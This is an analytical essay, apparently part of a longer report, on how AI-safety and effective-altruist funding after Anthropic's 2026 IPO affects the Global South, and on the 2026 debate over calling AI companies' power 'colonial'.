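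Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how these narratives affect public opinion. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

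The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In February that concern rose slightly. In May people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. A larger sample in June showed no such drop. Participants consistently thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

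The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines do not make Americans or Britons forget about bias and lost jobs. They show less about the effects of years of news coverage, and nobody in the Global South took part. They also cannot show where money goes, because a donor who worries about two dangers at once still cannot spend the same dollar on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, treating the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open the questions of funding and regulation.

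Whether AI safety takes money from work on present harms depends on what donors would otherwise have funded. An effective altruist who lost interest in AI safety might well buy malaria nets instead of supporting a data workers' union, in which case AI safety had been diverting money from people at risk of malaria rather than from the union.

Public bodies face a more direct choice about which dangers to study, because their staff can study only so much. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This is probably the best example of an official safety body setting aside a present harm. But the government justified the change by citing national security and crime, including fraud and child sexual abuse, which are also present harms. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is broader,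 with rules for credit-scoring software as well as for severe risks from the most capable models. However, the Act offers little help to an informal worker in Nairobi who cannot get a loan because of a local lender's software.

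## 2025 and 2026: AI fortunes turned into philanthropy

Donors also have to choose which dangers to address, and they may soon have far more money to spend. On 19 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it sold them at $83 a share and raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous initial public offering. That price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. Its founders and many of its staff have promised to give away much of their wealth, and some of them have close ties to effective altruism.

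### What the founders and staff have promised

Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values this promise at $112 billion at the offering price. The founders would keep about $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports that employees' shares and options were worth nearly $250 billion more. Anthropic matches shares that employees donate, and about half of employees take part. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that early employees could get a three-to-one match.

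Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its own shares, worth $75 billion at the offering price, into a Public Benefit Fund. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) repeats an estimate that the fund, the staff pledges and the matching could provide $156 billion. If that estimate excludes the founders' pledge, adding it brings the total to about $268 billion, or 18 per cent of the company, close to the 20 per cent that Anthropic gave in ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014.

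Much of the money may arrive slowly or not at all. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the price could fall a long way before then. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

It is also unclear how much of the money will go to poor countries. Peter Singer sees a "once-in-a-lifetime" chance to reduce extreme poverty. GiveDirectly has spent months preparing to send cash to many more households, partly by securing a supply of phones that cost about $15, since recipients need one to receive the money. But the donors can give to whatever they like. The US Treasury secretary says at least one founder will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children.

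The donors' own moral views could therefore matter a great deal. In 2010 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on GiveWell's blog that an adult's death was "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death". Olson reports that a former White House official recently publicised the remark as one of the "insane beliefs" of people at Anthropic. The view is not insane, and GiveWell's staff held a milder version of it in 2019. But the people IDinsight surveyed in Ghana and Kenya that year valued a young child's life at about 1.6 times an older person's. Relative to saving an adult, a donor with Amodei's 2010 view would value saving a young child only a fifth to a third as much as those respondents did. Amodei may well have changed his mind since then, but if he has not, nothing obliges him to take the respondents' answers into account.

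### Where Coefficient Giving's money went

In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis argues that EA has become "a playground and safety net" for a small, privileged group. Davis counts about $840 million in grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025. Nearly $490 million (58 per cent) went to long-term and existential risk, and about $150 million (18 per cent) to global health and development.

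These figures come from a database of EA grants that leaves out some of the money. Berger puts the 2025 total at over $1 billion. If it was $1 billion, about $160 million is missing. Depending on where that money went, long-term risk received between 49 and 65 per cent of the total, and global health between 15 and 31 per cent. Davis is therefore right that long-term risk received more. His claim that the long-term money went "overwhelmingly" to AI safety is harder to check. Berger reports that technical AI safety received $157 million, about a third of the $490 million, up from $46 million in 2024. The rest presumably includes AI policy, training programmes and work on pandemics.

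| Money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, all causes, 2025 (Berger) | Over $1 billion |
| Long-term and existential risk, 2025 (Jacobin) | Nearly $490 million |
| Technical AI safety only, 2025 (Berger) | $157 million |
| Global health and development, 2025 (Jacobin) | About $150 million |
| GiveWell, all grants, 2025 | $418 million |
| Coefficient Giving's commitment to GiveWell's grants, 2026 | $1 billion |

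GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025. This total overlaps with Coefficient Giving's, because Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had promised GiveWell $300 million for 2023 to 2025. If a third of that counted towards 2025, the two together spent about $470 million on global health, almost as much as Coefficient Giving spent on long-term risk. Many of GiveWell's donors do not consider themselves effective altruists, however, so the combined figure is a better measure of the movement's influence than of its members' choices.

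In 2026 the balance of funding moved sharply towards global health. Coefficient Giving raised its allocation to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from an initial $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026), about twice what Davis counts for all long-term risk in 2025. It then made its largest grant ever, $212 million towards a $276 million campaign for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

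Defenders can also point to results. Coefficient Giving believes, based on GiveWell's estimates, that its earlier support for GiveWell's recommendations saved over 100,000 lives. It gave slightly more than $1 billion over a decade, or roughly $10,000 per life saved, even though some of the money bought other benefits. Davis is unfair to call a movement that funds this work a "playground." But the lives saved do not justify every grant to a conference or fellowship, because that money could have bought more bed nets.

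The additional money will achieve less per dollar. Coefficient Giving used to look for grants that provided a year of healthy life for about $50 and will now pay up to $100. GiveWell has lowered its cost-effectiveness threshold from eight to six times its benchmark. Both thresholds are still demanding, and the slightly lower cost-effectiveness does not matter to a family that gets a bed net because of the change.

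Coefficient Giving's reasons for hurrying are more worrying. It expects other donors to give much more in the next few years, but says this depends on "the valuations of some extremely volatile assets". It calls the $1 billion "a one-off surge". If AI shares collapse, a health ministry that has planned around this year's money could lose much of it for reasons unconnected with malaria, and nobody in Kinshasa would have any say in the matter. This is dependence rather than control, since the donor is not using the money to dictate policy. Longer commitments would reduce the danger.

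The other reason is that Coefficient Giving thinks advanced AI, if all goes well, could make the world so rich that poor countries need much less aid, so it makes sense to spend the money sooner. This belief has led to more money for people who are poor now, whereas critics of longtermism expect ideas about the future to take money from them. The risk is that AI makes California much richer and leaves Congo poor, in which case donors will have already spent part of their money while Congo still needs aid.

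There seems to be no reliable public figure for the share of AI safety grants that reaches organisations in the Global South. Berger does not divide the grants by region, and counting head offices would be misleading because a British university can pay a researcher in Nairobi. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call for proposals in which Coefficient Giving offered $10–30 million for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in low- and middle-income countries. Even $30 million is less than a fifth of what Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety in 2025. The university's interest suggests that some of the money for research about poor countries may go to American institutions. Funders could settle how much reaches the Global South by publishing where their grantees' staff work.

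### Donors who hold shares in AI companies

Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects its share offering to bring the movement billions of dollars. Torres thinks this should worry people because of how effective altruists have handled large fortunes before. According to Torres, they recommended earning to give even at companies they considered immoral, and William MacAskill and others spread a false story that Sam Bankman-Fried lived modestly. The movement's umbrella organisation also spent $18.5 million on a country estate in Oxfordshire. Torres says most members learned of the purchase only through Torres's posts.

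These are good reasons for outside scrutiny of how EA organisations spend money, but they are weaker evidence about Anthropic, whose largest private investors reportedly include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, also dislikes the movement's new wealth but describes Anthropic's staff more carefully, as a mix of committed effective altruists, people who hide their sympathies and people who are merely curious.

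Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that EA is now too closely tied to AI companies to oppose them and too willing to let AI take charge of the future. Williams wants humanists to lead instead. A donor's shares create a conflict of interest even if the donor is unselfish. If a government paused the training of more powerful models and Anthropic's shares lost half their value, the founders' pledge would shrink by $56 billion. At $10,000 a life, that money could have saved 5.6 million people, though in practice the cost per life would rise steeply with such large sums. An effective altruist who wanted the pause would have to count those lives against it.

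This conflict remains even when donors give up their personal profit. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not gain from it, a spokesperson told *The New York Times*. That is to their credit, but if the nonprofit supports causes they care about, those causes still benefit when Anthropic does well.

Someone who shares Toby Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk should probably support an effective pause anyway, because it could save far more than 5.6 million lives. The conflict is more likely to influence people who are unsure, and it can do so without anyone noticing. Williams's conclusion is still too strong unless somebody can show that groups with such donors are less willing to oppose AI companies than similar groups without them. A researcher could test this fairly easily by comparing each group's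 statements about a pause with its funding sources.

A conflict of interest in San Francisco could harm Americans as much as Kenyans, so none of this is specifically colonial. But it matters more to poorer countries because they have fewer other ways to influence the companies. Abungu and colleagues want them to form coalitions that put pressure on AI developers. A coalition that relied on Anthropic's shareholders for its budget would find it harder to apply that pressure, and African groups that already depend on foreign grants have few other sources of funding.

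### How grants build a field

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe four channels through which people interested in EA and existential risk built AI safety into a field: safety research, prize competitions, forecasts of AI progress, and the online forums and career advice that bring people in. The channels reinforce one another. For example, a forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon makes a career in safety look urgent, and newcomers can learn from a prize which problems people in the field consider important. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and government, where they bring the same ideas to people who have never read the forums.

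The training programme MATS shows how much a small grant can do. Berger writes that it began as a student side project and got its first $250,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2019. Its first cohort under its present name had five fellows, and it now takes several cohorts a year and admits 4 to 7 per cent of applicants. MATS says that more than 80 per cent of its former participants work full time in AI safety and security. According to Berger, they make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes. He discloses that his wife joined MATS in December 2025.

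Davis could accurately cite this as an example of EA funding itself, and the group involved is small. But the funder also found talented people whom nobody else was paying, years before most governments took an interest. If a MATS selection panel overlooks a kind of danger or applicant, the companies and institutes that later hire MATS graduates may overlook it too.

Donors can influence who counts as an expert as well as what experts study. Taillandier and colleagues interviewed effective altruists and researchers on existential risk, and call the movement's work "technoscientific worldmaking". By this they mean that effective altruists fund technologies, challenge established experts and try to reshape whole fields to fit their own picture of the future. One interviewee said that hedge-fund employees had started GiveWell, philosophers had started Giving What We Can and Eliezer Yudkowsky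 had left school early. "Everybody is self-taught," the interviewee said, adding that critics had been right to raise this but that members had largely made up for it.

Effective altruists sometimes correct themselves. Giving What We Can lowered its estimate of the value of deworming pills in 2012, after reviewers found serious errors in the underlying figures. Work on AI risk can seldom be corrected so clearly. One interviewee called the large expected values in longtermist reasoning "kind of like magic numbers".

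Taillandier and colleagues also show that whether a problem counts as "neglected" depends on how it is defined, as when Max Dalton counted malaria among the neglected diseases. In AI, the problem of preventing a very capable system from escaping human control was neglected in 2015, when hardly anyone was paid to work on it. Many more people were studying surveillance, discrimination and labour conditions. If AI safety had included those subjects from the start, the field would have looked less neglected and more of its experts would have come from outside EA. The narrow definition was reasonable for a donor worried about extinction, but it helped determine whose knowledge the new field would use.

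Davis argues that AI safety no longer meets EA's own criteria. On neglectedness, he points to Anthropic's valuation and writes that hardly any problem in history has been less neglected economically. But the valuation reflects what investors expect to earn from AI, not spending on safety, and more money for building AI can make safety work more necessary. On tractability, Davis says nobody has a robust technical plan for safe AI. Berger replies, in effect, that better models have made safety experiments easier and that the main shortage by early 2025 was of money and people. A field can also make useful progress without a complete plan, as cancer research does.

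Davis's best objection is that safety research often makes AI products better. Training models on human ratings, for instance, makes them both less likely to produce abuse and easier to sell. A charity that pays for such work may be subsidising a company that could afford it. Donors should probably favour research that companies have little reason to fund, such as independent testing, or studies of harm in countries that bring in little revenue.

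Coefficient Giving recognises some of these dangers. Berger wants his staff to take more responsibility for solving whole problems, but warns against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". He thinks judging each proposal on its merits leaves more room for grantees' knowledge of local conditions. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) adds that the field should depend less on any single funder, including Coefficient Giving.

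Coefficient Giving plans to help start new funds, each run by a general manager with wide freedom to solve one problem. It offers $200,000 to $10 million to develop an idea and $10 million to $50 million or more to begin work. This would spread decisions among more people, but Coefficient Giving would have a large part in choosing them, and the plan does not require them to answer to anyone in the countries where they work. Giving people from those countries a seat on each fund's board would cost very little.

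### Donors outside effective altruism

Donors outside effective altruism also have this kind of influence. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) estimate that donors and development agencies spend $350–600 million a year on AI in developing countries, with about a dozen institutions providing most of it. They know of no institution among these that makes independent evaluation of the AI system a binding condition of funding. The title refers to *Open Veins of Latin America*, Eduardo Galeano's history of how outsiders drained the region's wealth. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that data, decisions and value now move north in the same way.

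They found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over ten years. Latin American governments alone have used at least 234 algorithms. One scores 3.9 million children for their risk of harm, using 280 pieces of information about each. Galdon Clavell's organisation, Eticas, audited this algorithm and found that it mainly detected poverty and often scored children unlike any in its training data. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institution that commissioned the report never released it.

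Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to require evaluation, pay for it and agree in advance to publish the results. They cite medicine, where the share of large publicly funded heart trials with positive results fell from 57 per cent to 8 per cent after researchers had to register trials before running them. This suggests that many earlier successes had not been real. Eticas sells audits and would gain from such a rule, but the unpublished report is a strong argument for it.

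Foreign funders who impose conditions also exercise outside control, even when the conditions are good. Galdon Clavell and Magaard see this problem and insist that people in the regions concerned carry out the evaluations. Otherwise, they warn, funders would be "re-importing Northern terms under a new name".

Their findings weaken the case for singling out EA. If anything, the wider field of AI for development needs more of EA's insistence on evidence. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also show how gifts can make recipients dependent on a supplier. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership offering grants, technical support and free use of Anthropic's models to health, education and anti-poverty programmes in poorer countries. The partnership may produce many useful services, but they would all be built on one company's models, and nobody knows what they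 would pay once the subsidy ended. Clinics would be safer with grants that let them switch to other models.

Governments spend more on AI safety than they did before 2023, but the amounts are still small. Some defenders of the present arrangement expect governments to replace private donors. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average budget of the national safety institutes at $10 million, or about $110 million in total for the eleven members they count in the international network. Coefficient Giving alone spent more than that on technical safety in 2025.

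Governments in the Global South spend much more on developing AI than on overseeing it. Brazil's national plan provides about $4.25 billion up to 2028, with less than 0.5%, or at most about $21 million, for oversight and governance. But Brazil is free to change its budget, and could pay for many audits without foreign donors.

### Gifts and binding shares of profit

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes a fund that could grow very large without giving recipients any right to the money. The company may use it for donations to charities or for payments to "specific populations", such as workers who lose out because of AI. If shareholders approve, the fund will start at 5 per cent of the company's value. The board can add another 2 per cent each time that value rises by 50 per cent above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, the first such increase could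 take the fund from $75 billion to about $157 billion. But Anthropic will own the fund outright, and the board may decide to add nothing.

The best-known binding alternative is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in a 2020 report from Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Before anyone knew which AI company would succeed, a company would sign a contract to give away part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large. One possible threshold is 1 per cent of the world's economic output, now more than $1 trillion a year. Companies might agree because such profits are unlikely, which makes the expected cost of the promise low.

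Suppose a company signs a windfall clause promising 20 per cent of any annual profit above $1.1 trillion. If it made $1.5 trillion, it would owe $80 billion for that year, and a court could order it to pay. It would owe nothing on a profit of $1 trillion, which is more than any company has ever made. A windfall clause would therefore have raised no money by now, whereas Anthropic's founders could start giving next year. The clause is better understood as insurance against a future in which one company captures a large part of the world's income.

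*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers sharing computing power and access to AI systems as well as money. Computing power might help a country more than cash if it wants its own researchers to build and test models, but cash is more useful to a family that cannot afford food. Shared access would do little for a country if the supplier could later withdraw it.

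A binding promise settles whether the money comes, but not who decides how to spend it. If a windfall clause paid into a foundation run by the company's founders, an African government would have no more say than it has over Coefficient Giving, and the answer to Nkrumah's question about power would not change. A fund could give recipient countries some control through seats on its board and votes on its budget, and taxes would give them more. A Kenyan tax on AI companies' local sales would raise far less than Anthropic's founders have promised to give away, but Kenya's parliament could decide how to spend it.

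## 2026: the dispute over whether colonialism is the right word

In 2026 several writers who broadly agreed that AI companies have too much power over countries like Kenya disagreed about whether to call that power "colonial". The most prominent person to use the word was Pope Leo XIV, in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching) about protecting people in an age of AI. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Leo signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on workers and employers in the industrial age. The Vatican released it ten days later.

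Couldry and Mejias (2026), in *AI's Colonial Reckoning*, report that Pope Leo used "colonialism" to describe the AI industry's power, which they take as a warning about "global corporate domination". On their reading, he was accusing companies rather than states or charitable donors. Critics who want to apply the word to an EA foundation therefore have to make that case themselves.

Other writers that year applied the word to foreign ownership of technology. Common Dreams' *Oligarchical AI Neocolonialism* (2026), an opinion piece, imagines a country whose banks, courts, hospitals and farms run on servers, algorithms and patents that belong to foreigners, making its people "permanent digital tenants". Times Higher Education's *In post-colonial Africa, the ethical neutrality of AI is pure fantasy* calls the big technology companies empires that extract data, and complains of "governance from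 elsewhere". But a country that rents its technology from foreign owners is ruled by them only if they can also control what it does.

### Slobodian's objections to "empire"

Quinn Slobodian, a historian at Boston University, thinks the language of empire adds more outrage than analysis. In The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, he calls it "a rhetoric of shock", but credits it with at least directing attention to power, land and energy, whereas earlier critics of technology had written as if phones controlled people's minds.

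Slobodian first objects to comparing a website's terms of service to the Requerimiento, the edict that Spanish conquerors read to people who could not understand it. People under direct colonial rule could hardly fail to notice who ruled them, whereas most people never see companies collecting their data and often learn of it only when someone tells them. He argues that to defend the comparison, a critic would have to say that users have internalized their oppression, an idea that is contested and hard to test.

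This is a good objection to calling phone users colonial subjects. It is weaker against the charge of neocolonialism, because Nkrumah argued that a country can look independent while outsiders direct its economy. It also doesn't apply to the labellers in Nairobi, who knew they were working for foreign companies on poor terms. Slobodian accepts that subordination sometimes becomes visible, for instance when a driver loses a job because of an algorithm or an army uses one to help choose targets.

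Slobodian also doubts that the word explains anything new. Decades ago, poor countries worried that a foreign company would leave, or that Washington would intervene, if they chose the wrong policy, and people spoke of Firestone's "empire of rubber" in Liberia. Governments have since become much better at blocking digital services and forcing companies to obey them. He says calling corporate power an empire "does no harm, but it also adds little analytically".

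He concedes that the label can still help people organise. *Resisting Data Colonialism* (2023), a handbook for activists, brings together campaigns against mining in the Mexican state of Chiapas, Google's data centre in Cerrillos and surveillance in the Brazilian city of Recife. These campaigners face different opponents, and a shared name makes it easier for them to see one another as allies. This is a practical reason to keep the word, but it doesn't show that the word is accurate.

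### Compradors, creoles and counter-colonization

Slobodian's most useful objections come from the history of empires. Empires wanted "minimal outlays for maximal returns", so they governed and traded through local intermediaries, whom he calls compradors. Popular accounts leave these people out by dividing everyone into colonisers and colonised. Couldry and Mejias mention go-betweens who translated for the conquerors out of fear, but Slobodian argues that intermediaries were essential to colonialism throughout its history, whether they sourced the goods colonisers wanted or governed on their behalf.

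Trade also went in more than one direction. Much of the silver from Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, mattered to Europeans because China wanted it and had little interest in their other goods. Slobodian wants critics to explain what local partners and customers gained from this trade, including pleasure, though he does not present it as fair. Phones give people films and company and save them time on errands, and he asks what critics of digital empires will do if people "don't want to be liberated".

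The comprador objection improves the colonial comparison more than it refutes it. A critic who took the objection seriously would study both Meta and the Kenyan politicians and managers who gain from outsourcing. The objection does rule out the simplest version of the charge, in which all the harm comes from abroad.

Slobodian's second term is "creole", which he uses for people who belong partly to the colonisers' world and partly to that of the colonised. More than half of Americans have money in big technology companies, through shares, pensions or funds. If a nurse in Ohio has a third of her $60,000 pension in technology shares and those shares rise by 10 per cent, she gains $2,000, some of which comes from data about people like her. Slobodian says it is hard to find a parallel for this in the history of empires.

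He limits the point to the Global North, which matters because a data labeller in Nairobi may use the same apps as the nurse but probably has no such pension. The creole objection therefore weakens Couldry and Mejias's claim that office workers in Boston and Nairobi are subject to the same colonialism, but it doesn't weaken the older charge against the North. The creoles who led Spanish America to independence went on ruling its Indigenous people, and American users could likewise win a share of the profits without helping data workers.

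Slobodian uses "counter-colonization" to mean gaining the practical ability to exercise the sovereignty a country already has in law. His model is the campaign of the 1970s and 1980s for a New International Economic Order and a matching order for information. Latin American governments were prominent in the campaign, and they wanted to end the North's control of cables, news services and much else. The title of his essay refers to the 1955 conference in Bandung, Indonesia, where Asian and African governments met to find a path independent of the great powers. A "Silicon Bandung" would let poorer countries use foreign technology on terms they had negotiated. Brazil has made a start by forcing Elon Musk's company X to comply with its law and by promoting data centres at home.

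Slobodian suggests two reasons why critics of data colonialism seldom call for national control. The most successful example is China, which built its own technology companies behind a wall of censorship. Many of these critics also follow Quijano, who argued that colonial hierarchies survived independence, so they expect a new elite to capture whatever the nation takes over. Both worries are reasonable, but critics who distrust both companies and governments have trouble explaining who should run the servers.

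### What Couldry and Mejias answered

Couldry and Mejias replied on 1 December 2026. They reduce colonialism to two principles: a drive to seize vast assets around the world "for the benefit of extractive elites", and a way of thinking that justifies the seizure. They argue that AI companies fit both, because they treat almost everything that artists and writers make as training material and use large amounts of land and natural resources.

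Couldry and Mejias's reply deals well with the complaint that they have mistaken ordinary capitalism for something else. They agree with Slobodian that capitalism still orders the world economy. They say they are tracing how colonialism led to capitalism's present stage, and they deny that the present is "a cheap copy of the past". Their theory therefore does not require a choice between the words "colonialism" and "capitalism".

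They also insist on separating empire, which they connect with political structures, from colonialism. This makes Slobodian's point that real empires delegated power and layered one sovereignty on another a weaker objection to their theory, though it remains a problem for Karen Hao and others who write of AI "empires". Neither principle requires colonised people to know that somebody is taking their assets, so the invisibility of data collection is no longer an objection.

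Couldry and Mejias avoid these objections by defining colonialism very broadly. Neither of their principles mentions a people losing the power to govern itself, which is what colonialism usually means. Their definition would also cover a worldwide oil cartel with good public relations. The word "seize" also covers very different losses. A novelist whose books a company copies may lose income but still has the books and a vote, whereas a farmer whom settlers drove off the land often had neither land nor a vote.

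The two principles alone do not settle the questions about compradors and creoles either. It is hard to say who the "extractive elites" are if officials in Nairobi and nurses in Ohio share the gains. A few founders and large investors probably receive most of the gains, but calling them the elites for that reason is an argument about shares of income, which would be just as good without the word "colonial".

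Slobodian was not the first to prefer another explanation. *Theorising Digital Dispossession* offers a Marxist one, in which platforms profit from the unpaid work people do by posting, searching and clicking. It borrows from the geographer David Harvey, who argued that capitalism grows partly by dispossessing people. In 2021 Couldry and Mejias had pointed out that Harvey's theory turns dispossession, the central act of colonialism, into a tool of capitalism. *Decolonising “Data Colonialism” Propositions for Investigating the Realpolitik of Today’s Networked Ecology* objects that Couldry and Mejias treat colonialism as having a fixed essence and overlook its material history. Their 2026 definition seems more open to that objection than their earlier work, because it leaves out so much of what varied from one colony to another.

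### Studying one colonial history at a time

In the 2026 commentary *Uneven development*, Orit Halpern takes a position between the two sides. Halpern accepts that colonial history still shapes how companies and states collect data, but warns against reducing that history to broad analogies between old empires and new platforms. Halpern argues that researchers should use archives to trace how a particular colonial arrangement survived, changed or broke down, so that they can show how colonialism produced a present inequality rather than use the term only as a metaphor.

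In *Colonialismo de datos*, Couldry and Mejías (2026) tell the story of King Lobengula, who ruled the northern Ndebele in what is now Zimbabwe. When Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company was putting up telegraph wires in Lobengula's territory in the late nineteenth century, the king's advisers suspected that the white men meant to tie him up with the wires. They remained suspicious after hearing what a telegraph was for, since they already had drums and smoke signals.

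They were wrong about the method but right to distrust the company, which went to war with the Ndebele in 1893 and put down further risings in 1896. One of its pretexts was that local people had stolen copper wire to make ornaments and hunting tools. The telegraph helped the colonisers raise the alarm and move troops. By 1930 European immigrants were 5 per cent of the population and held about half of the land (nearly 200,000 square kilometres), at least nineteen times as much per person as everyone else.

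Here one can trace each step from a communications network to a military advantage and then to the loss of land, although the company also had an army. For AI, a critic would need to identify similar steps by showing who controls a particular system, what it lets them do, and what somebody else loses as a result. French companies' use of data workers in Madagascar is a promising case, because colonial rule left a French-speaking workforce there.

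Mirca Madianou's idea of "technocolonialism" is already narrower in this way. It concerns humanitarian agencies that collect data from refugees and other people in crisis, in places shaped by colonial rule. Couldry and Mejias worried in 2021 that it did not make clear what to say about poor people in rich countries, when companies and governments collect their data too. By Halpern's standard that is hardly a fault, because a theory about refugee camps does not also have to explain welfare offices in Indiana.

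### What Africans decide for themselves

Another objection is that using the word "colonial" too broadly can hide what people in former colonies decide for themselves. In 2017 the sociologist Antonio Casilli warned of a "neocolonialism pitfall", which Couldry and Mejias summarise as the mistake of treating every unequal relation between countries as neocolonial, so that former colonies look like mere victims of outside power.

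Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, a Nigerian philosopher at Cornell University, gives the fullest version of this argument in *Against Decolonisation* (2022). He separates two meanings of "decolonisation". In the original sense, a colony becomes self-governing and directs its own politics and economy. In the newer sense, a former colony must give up every idea, institution and practice that retains a trace of the colonial past. Táíwò supports the original meaning and wants scholars to abandon the newer one.

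One of Táíwò's counterexamples is the bandleader King Sunny Ade, whose band played jùjú, a music with Yorùbá roots, on electric guitars and other foreign instruments. Táíwò thinks it absurd to call such music less African because of where the guitar came from. He argues that people took what they found useful and changed it, both during and after colonial rule, and that scholars who look only for colonial influence miss this creativity.

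Táíwò acknowledges colonialism's effects and does not defend it. His introduction describes a week when students from Cotonou, in what is now Benin, visited his school in Ìbàdàn. The two groups practised English and French on each other, and learned only on the last evening that nearly all of them were Yorùbá. Hull (2023), in *A decolonisation that dare not speak its name*, notes that Táíwò calls the prevailing negative view of colonialism justified. The Sunday News, a Zimbabwean newspaper, was therefore wrong to report him as arguing that Africa's present troubles have nothing to do with colonialism. He asks writers to say exactly how colonialism explains a given case, and why that explanation is better than the alternatives.

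Nyamnjoh (2024), of the University of Cape Town, agrees that some scholars police who counts as authentically African. Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni, one of Táíwò's opponents, had described scholars like Táíwò as "enchanted by Euro-modernity". But Nyamnjoh argues that Táíwò's book mostly confines its real targets to the footnotes. The two thinkers it discusses openly, Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o and Kwasi Wiredu, do not want Africans to reject foreign ideas. In Nyamnjoh's view, Táíwò has refuted one kind of intellectual decolonisation, and there are better kinds.

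His argument also applies to African researchers such as Cecil Abungu who take the risk of extinction seriously. Calling them enchanted is a way to avoid answering their reasons. African critics who think AI safety is a distraction also deserve to have their reasons answered.

However, people can exercise agency and still accept unfair terms, as Venezuela's data workers did. Táíwò's argument is strongest against loose claims of coloniality that treat foreign origin as evidence of domination. It is much weaker against a charge of neocolonialism, because even his preferred meaning of decolonisation requires a country to direct its own economy.

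### An invented grant to an institute in Nairobi

Much depends on facts that the word "colonialism" leaves out, as a hypothetical grant shows. Suppose a San Francisco foundation, whose donors are effective altruists with shares in an AI company, offers $1 million a year for three years to an AI safety institute in Nairobi. The institute is a Kenyan non-profit with twelve staff and $250,000 a year from other sources, and it advises the ministry drafting Kenya's AI rules. The grant would pay it to test whether new models help people make biological weapons and whether they give dangerous answers in Kiswahili.

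To show that the grant is extractive, a critic has to show that more value leaves Kenya than the grant brings in. Suppose the contract obliges the institute to give its Kiswahili tests to an American company, which would otherwise have paid $1.5 million a year for them. If the institute had no power to change that clause, Kenya loses a net half a million dollars' worth of work each year, and the grant is extractive. It is not extractive if the institute owns the tests and can sell them at a price it negotiates. If the institute publishes them, the company benefits, but Kenyan developers can too, and the foundation has paid for the work.

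The institute can easily refuse the grant before spending any of it, but refusing becomes much harder once it has hired ten people with the money. Suppose that in the second year the foundation asks it to withdraw a report on the company whose shares the donors hold. If the foundation can stop paying at once, refusing would cost the institute 80 per cent of its income, and without savings it might close within weeks. The foundation then controls the institute, even if it never stops paying. The institute can refuse if the contract guarantees the remaining payments whatever it publishes, or if another donor would step in. The best evidence would be an occasion when it did refuse, and what happened next.

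Even a funder that controlled the institute would not control Kenya unless the ministry depended on the institute's advice and could not replace or ignore it. The grant is worth less than 0.001 per cent of Kenya's annual output, so the government could pay for the work itself.

The institute's director might be a comprador in Slobodian's sense or an example of the agency Táíwò describes. Her foreign salary is consistent with both, so her behavior when her aims conflict with the foundation's would be more revealing. If she always changes her plans and tells the ministry what the foundation wants it to hear, she is an intermediary. If she uses the foundation's money to build something she would have wanted anyway, she has turned a foreign resource to her own ends.

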